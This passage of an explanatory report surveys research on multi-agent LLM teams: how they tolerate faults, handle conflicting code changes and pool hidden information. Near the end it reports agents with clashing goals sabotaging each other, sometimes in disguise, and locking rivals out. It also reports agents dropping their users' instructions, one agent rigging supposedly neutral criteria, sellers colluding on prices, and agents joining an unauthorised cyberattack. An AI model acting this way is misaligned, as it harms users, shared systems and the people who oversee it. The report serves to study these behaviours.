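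The direct route mostly removed visible failures. In the runs with complete records, unnoticed failures were only slightly less common in flat runs (16.6%) than in sequential ones (17.6%). Because other failures became much rarer, the unnoticed share of all failures rose from 18.6% to 51.6%. Adding backup to a team may therefore make failures less frequent but more likely to go unnoticed.

Different faults also need different repairs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of repair on 106 failed runs. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates rescued 67.9% of the runs. Checking whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetching it again if it wasn't, rescued the other 32.1%. Resending a damaged message only delivers the same wrong information again, so the agent has to fetch the evidence from its source.

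Even a strong model can't use evidence it doesn't receive. In a matched comparison, switching to a different model fixed at most 4.5% of failures, while switching to the flat layout fixed 19% to 27%.

The results are useful for designing a team, but they don't show that a team is more robust than one agent, because the study has no single-agent baseline. A single agent would avoid these faults because it sends no messages to other agents, although its tool calls could still fail.

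### Many agents on the same question

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did compare teams with a single agent, and the teams coped much better with faults. In each team, 10 to 20 agents duplicate the work by answering the same question separately. They then revise their answers over two more rounds after seeing those of the agents they are linked to, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

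In each round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the team's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

R = (1/F(0)) ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

R is the average accuracy over all error rates p, divided by the accuracy without faults. For a single agent that answers once, accuracy falls linearly as p rises, so R is 0.5 if its random answers are never right. The teams that Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed had R values between 0.77 and 0.86 on mathematics, general knowledge and chess questions.

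Voting works best against random faults. If six of ten agents answer a mathematics question at random, they will probably give six different wrong answers, so three matching correct answers are enough to win. But if the six share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong answer, they would outvote the other four.

R also doesn't measure how good a team is to begin with. One team in the chess tests had a resilience of 0.812 but an accuracy of only 40.6%. The protection also requires many model calls, with ten agents making 30 over three rounds. A fairer comparison would be with a vote over 30 separate answers from a single agent, with the same chance that each answer is random.

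Adding agents and links generally raised resilience, but only slightly once a team was well designed. On mathematics, the score rose from 0.813 with 10 agents and 10 links to 0.853 with 20 agents and 60 links. In one 10-agent example, the method chose a decentralised network in which every agent had the same number of links.

The position of a faulty agent can matter as much as the number of faulty agents. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, tested networks of seven agents, six of them faulty. In a star-shaped network, each outer agent is linked only to the central one. When the sound agent was at the centre of such a network, 94.3% of the agents' final answers to safety questions were right, compared with 34.3% when it was on the outside. On mathematics questions, the figures were 87.1% and 74.3%.

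Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones, so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. Their direction is consistent with Anthropic's warning that an orchestrated system stops when its coordinator fails.

### Replacing an agent that fails

A team that divides its work can also recover by replacing the failed agent. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) attaches a monitoring program to each agent and routes all messages through it. If the agent doesn't respond in time, another agent creates a replacement and gives it the same role. Agents also review each other's work against criteria for each role. If an agent's work keeps failing the review, the system replaces that agent too and gives the new one a revised role description.

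Lee and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini by terminating each agent with a probability of 30%. The table shows success rates in percent, first in normal conditions and then with terminations. AgentVerse, an existing framework for teams, has no such repair mechanism.

| Task | Single agent | AgentVerse | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop programs | 66.0 → 0 | 66.5 → 32.9 | 75.3 → 71.1 |
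| Web applications | 45.7 → 0 | 52.0 → 12.0 | 59.7 → 54.0 |
| Research with tools | 28.6 → 0 | 24.3 → 13.2 | 32.7 → 29.9 |
| Science questions | 64.1 → 0 | 62.5 → 28.6 | 67.7 → 61.9 |

MA-Mesh lost only 3 to 6 points. The single agent's zeros exaggerate its weakness, however, because the experimenters ensured that every run had at least one affected agent, so the single agent always died. If it had died in only 30% of runs, it would have completed about 46% of the desktop programs. It also had no way to restart. A restart script like the one in Carlini's C compiler project might have brought it close to its normal score.

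Mutual review and replacement gave the system its robustness and nearly all of its advantage over a single agent. In a harsher test on web applications, which combined terminations with scrambled instructions and outputs, the full system scored 49.8%. It scored 17.6% without mutual review, 4.1% without replacement, and zero without either. In normal conditions, the team without either mechanism scored 46.1%, about the same as the single agent's 45.7%, so dividing the work brought almost no benefit by itself on these tasks.

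The monitoring programs detected every terminated agent, but only 75% to 98% of the agents whose output had been scrambled. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to catch, because a plausible but wrong report looks more like good work than scrambled text does. Lee and colleagues assume that the monitoring programs and the agent that creates replacements never fail.

### Why errors spread in some teams but not in others

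In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams of agents failed to craft items in Minecraft much more often than a single agent did. But the teams in *ResMAS* and *MA-Mesh* withstood faults better than a single agent. These results are compatible because the experiments differed in their tasks, faults and amount of backup.

In crafting, each action depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake affects what the team can do next. The questions in *ResMAS* involve no such sequence. An agent that gives a bad answer in the first round can replace it in the second, with no actions taken in between.

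The faults were also easier to handle in the experiments where teams did well. A timeout detects a terminated agent, and random answers rarely agree. Kim and colleagues did not inject faults, so their teams had to cope with the agents' own mistakes, which can look convincing. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such a case in forecasting, where a chain of agents settled on a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

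Extra agents don't provide a backup unless the system compares their outputs. In Kim and colleagues' independent teams, nothing did this, so a good result couldn't replace a bad one. In *ResMAS*, every agent attempts every question, and the vote discards the outliers.

Even duplicated work can spread errors if the agents influence each other. In another forecasting case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer*, agents criticised each other's forecasts, and a correct minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. Zhou, Liu and colleagues also saw agents give up correct answers after reading wrong ones, and they used these cases to rewrite each agent's instructions. Without this rewriting, resilience fell. Their finding that more links make a team more resilient may therefore depend on faults being random and easy to doubt. Plausible mistakes could spread to more agents through the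 same links.

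## What do agents do when their parts of the work depend on each other or conflict?

Agents can interfere with each other when they change the same code, hold different pieces of the evidence or pursue goals that exclude one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments on all three situations. Most of the agents were peers, with no authority over each other. In a strict orchestrated system, subagents report only to the orchestrator, so some of the problems Anthropic found don't arise.

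### A search for software flaws

Anthropic told 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents all had the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, other agents each searched an assigned part of the code without any contact with each other.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents found about twelve times as many flaws in total, but about three times as many per million tokens (about 10, compared with 3).

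The search areas also differed. The independent agents had to stay in each project's core directories, and about half of the 266 flaws were elsewhere. In the core directories, the coordinating agents found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, even counting all the tokens they used. Anthropic calls this comparable to the independent agents' 3. The coordinating agents may still have a modest advantage, but the difference could easily be chance if each method ran only once.

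Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic describes the two methods as largely complementary. But the independent search adds less than the coordinated one. The coordinating agents found more than half of the independent agents' flaws, so adding the independent search would have contributed only nine more.

The coordinating agents could also choose where to look, built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found more too. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent working alone can find a flaw within one piece of code. Coordination may help more when agents have to connect findings from different places.

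This result also applies to orchestrated systems, because an orchestrator could run the independent search by giving each subagent a directory. When work splits into independent parts like this, letting the agents talk to each other seems to add little benefit per token.

### Building one game together

Anthropic's next test required agents to combine their work, unlike the flaw search, where they didn't need each other's results. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Some groups were told only to form teams and cooperate. Others received a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, or had a chief executive agent that assigned the work.

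These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and they were very hard to learn.

The models differed in how their agents combined code. Agents propose changes in "pull requests", which take effect when someone merges them. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes.

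To measure sharing, Anthropic calculated how much of each file other agents had written, and gave more weight to files the agent had written more of. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a small contribution to someone else's file adds little to the score.

Agents that work in separate files may get a low score simply because they divided the job well. A low score becomes a problem when no agent is responsible for the connections between the files, as in the Lua interpreter that Lyu and colleagues studied.

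The chief executive version comes closest to an orchestrated system, but Anthropic gives no separate figures for it. Its agents also stayed active in a shared repository for all 12 hours, whereas subagents finish one bounded subtask and report back. The result suggests that appointing a leader isn't enough to coordinate a large group, but is weak evidence about a strict orchestrator.

### Conflicting requests, with and without an orchestrator

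Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) directly compared peers with an orchestrator in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. Each task consists of two requests to change the same codebase.

In "complementary" tasks, the two changes have to fit together. They don't if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests affect the same lines, and combining two separate solutions fails. For example, one request might use a function's second argument to select fields, while the other uses it to make the output compact. Giving each its own argument satisfies both requests.

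The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests, in percent. The open-model figures are averages over six combinations of model and harness.

| Design | Contradictory, Opus 4.8 | Complementary, Opus 4.8 | Contradictory, open models | Complementary, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
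| Two agents taking turns | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Two agents at once, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |

With Opus 4.8, the orchestrator failed 42% of the time on contradictory tasks, compared with 84% for the unaware peers. With the open models, it failed a third less often than the unaware peers. However, it did no better than a single agent on these tasks. On complementary tasks with the open models, it did worse than peers that could exchange messages. The orchestrator may have run its subagents one after another, which alone would prevent many conflicts.

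The peers had more trouble making their changes work together than writing the code. In 58% of their failures on contradictory tasks with Opus 4.8, each agent's change passed its own tests, but no combination of the two changes worked. Even when the agents could run the tests for their own requests, they satisfied both requests only 38% of the time, compared with 98% for a single agent with all the tests.

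Messages helped little because agents often read them too late or not at all. Mediratta and colleagues found that most agents sent a message before editing anything, but recipients read only 21% to 23% of messages before their own first edit and left about a third unread. The messages were usually relevant. In 88% of conversations about contradictory tasks, the agents discussed the code they were both about to change.

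The peers did much better when each also received the other's request word for word and an instruction to solve both together. Opus 4.8's success on contradictory tasks rose to 56%. In these runs, the agents gave one of them ownership of the disputed code in 85% of the conversations about contradictory tasks. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for those without. An orchestrator starts with both advantages because it knows both requests and can decide who changes what.

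An earlier study, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also found that messages between peers reduced conflicting edits without significantly raising the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half as often as one agent that did both parts.

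In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent also meant another feature to build, some decline was inevitable. But if every feature had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have fallen only to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so the extra work alone doesn't seem to explain the drop.

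Both studies used tasks likely to cause conflicts, so they show how badly peers handle a conflict but not how often one occurs in ordinary projects.

### Why copies of one model make the same choices

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of its context and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies of a model with the same context and settings assign the same probabilities, so if one option is far more likely than the rest, most copies choose it.

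Anthropic saw agents make the same or similar choices several times. In an early version of the game test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code. Agents with no guidance on what to write gave several stories the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents in a group each had to build something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems that they could have warned each other about.

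Similar choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

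In another test, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Colluding to keep prices high depends on the agents having separate interests, so it is mainly a risk among peers. Subagents, like peers, can overload a shared resource unless the orchestrator rations access.

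Copies therefore bring less variety to a team than one might expect from their number. Suppose a model tries a promising but unusual approach 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten copies tries it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A single agent on a different model that tries it 30% of the time would be more likely to try it than all ten copies together.

More capable models can be more prone to shared errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of several models on the card game Hanabi. Three copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as expected from the model's accuracy and the questions' difficulty. Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini showed no such excess.

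Similarity between agents can also be useful. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal had to settle, without negotiating, which of them would take it. With five of the seven models, they agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts. Copies that reason alike can predict each other, which helps when they need one shared answer but not when they need to explore several.

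Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different contexts and often different models. An orchestrator can also vary its subagents' contexts by giving them different subtasks, but this doesn't help when several copies vote on the same question, since they may share the same errors.

### Can a team keep its variety?

Using different models helps only if the agents don't start to imitate each other. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a space. Each model was best on some problems. The mixed team never scored zero on a problem, while every single-model team did at least once.

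This variety shrank once the agents read each other's complete solutions. The average distance between solutions, which measures how much they differ, fell from 0.315 to 0.229. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, debate raised scores by 0.012 in teams that used one model but lowered them by 0.078 in mixed teams. When agents wrote their solutions separately and another agent combined them, scores rose slightly in both kinds of team, by 0.012 and 0.016. Strict orchestration has the same structure, since the subagents don't read each other's work.

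It is less certain that mixing models helps, because most of the measured benefit came from one problem. Without that problem, the benefit fell from 0.188 to 0.014, a remainder that could be due to chance.

An orchestrator doesn't keep agents' views varied if it passes everyone's views back to the group. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which an orchestrator wrote code and four reviewers scored it over five rounds. Each reviewer had a different concern, such as security or readability. After each round, the orchestrator revised the code and sent it to all the reviewers. Their scores became more alike and more extreme, and changed less from round to round.

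Some convergence in the reviewers' scores is reasonable, because every reviewer should score better code higher, and the overall rate of security flaws fell by up to half. But certain kinds of flaw became more common in programs that the reviewers judged ready to use. Neither rerunning the team with new random choices nor mixing models solved this. Models from different companies may also share blind spots. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they pick the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

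Shared training and discussion both make agents' answers less varied. To separate the two effects, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) paired each group discussion with a run in which the same agents worked alone. The agents ended up with more extreme opinions in groups than alone. An orchestrator can avoid the effect of discussion by collecting each agent's answer before the agents talk to each other, but the effect of shared training would remain.

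### Facts that only one agent knows

A team may also have all the information it needs but fail to use it. Psychologists study this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and each person also knows something that points to the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites an analysis of many such studies that found human groups spend much more time on shared facts than on facts only one member knows.

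Anthropic gave groups of four agents tasks of this kind, such as choosing between two job candidates, and ran 400 episodes per model. After a discussion, each agent voted. The majority chose correctly in about 85% of episodes with Claude Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of the other models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, because the shared facts misled them.

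*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) describes a task in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that two towns have good facilities, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the footpaths to a hill. One agent knows that the river is almost level with the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. The other two know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a fire has blocked it. The agents must combine these facts to see that the hill, which people can still reach by road, is the right choice.

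Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups were right more often than GPT-4.1 groups (38.5% against 23.3%), even though individual people with all the facts were right less often than GPT-4.1 with all the facts (60.4% against 73.3%). Larger groups of agents tended to do worse, although the tasks also changed with group size.

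The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to include everything it knew in its first message. They scored 80.0% when each agent shared one or two relevant facts, gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and summarised the evidence before voting.

These results partly apply to systems with an orchestrator. Subagents that report separately can't persuade each other to agree too early, but they still have to decide what to include, and a short report may omit a fact that matters only when combined with another subagent's. Li, Naito and Shirado also added an agent that summarised what the others had disclosed. This raised the GPT-4.1 groups' score only to 24.1%, because a summary can't include facts that no agent has mentioned, so an orchestrator would need to ask for them.

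An agent would also need to know which other agents to believe. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to choose the best route and make other decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. Newer models generally did better. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

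Like an orchestrator, the agent relied on reports about things it couldn't see. It could detect the lies only because the scouts' reports overlapped and sometimes contradicted each other. An orchestrator that divides a task without overlap saves money but loses this way of noticing a bad report.

### Incompatible goals

Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible goals. Each had to translate the same program, running on a shared machine, into a different programming language. The agents had four hours and didn't know about each other at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

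With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, sometimes in disguise. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out or all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that their instructions conflicted, apologised, removed their harmful code and agreed a truce, often asking a person to decide.

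The agents reached a truce in 98% of Mythos 5's episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. These results cover only final outcomes, and in some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and made peace.

More capable models did not consistently cooperate better. Anthropic notes that its more capable models could also take forceful action sooner, and in the game test, Mythos Preview agents shared less code than Sonnet 5 agents. Li, Naito and Shirado similarly found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well groups of its agents pooled information. Mythos 5 did best in several of Anthropic's tests, but a LessWrong post raises the question of whether it learned to cooperate on its own or because Anthropic trained it to.

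A truce can also leave some users without what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions and accepted the result. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

This kind of conflict arises mainly between peers. A strict orchestrator has one goal, and if its instructions clash, it can withdraw one of them. Limiting subagents' permissions would also give them fewer ways to harm each other. The problem returns if two people, or two orchestrators, send agents to work on the same project without knowing about each other.

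Training subagents to obey might reduce such conflicts, but it is also risky. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped cause an incident in which a group of its agents deferred to one another and joined an unauthorised cyberattack.
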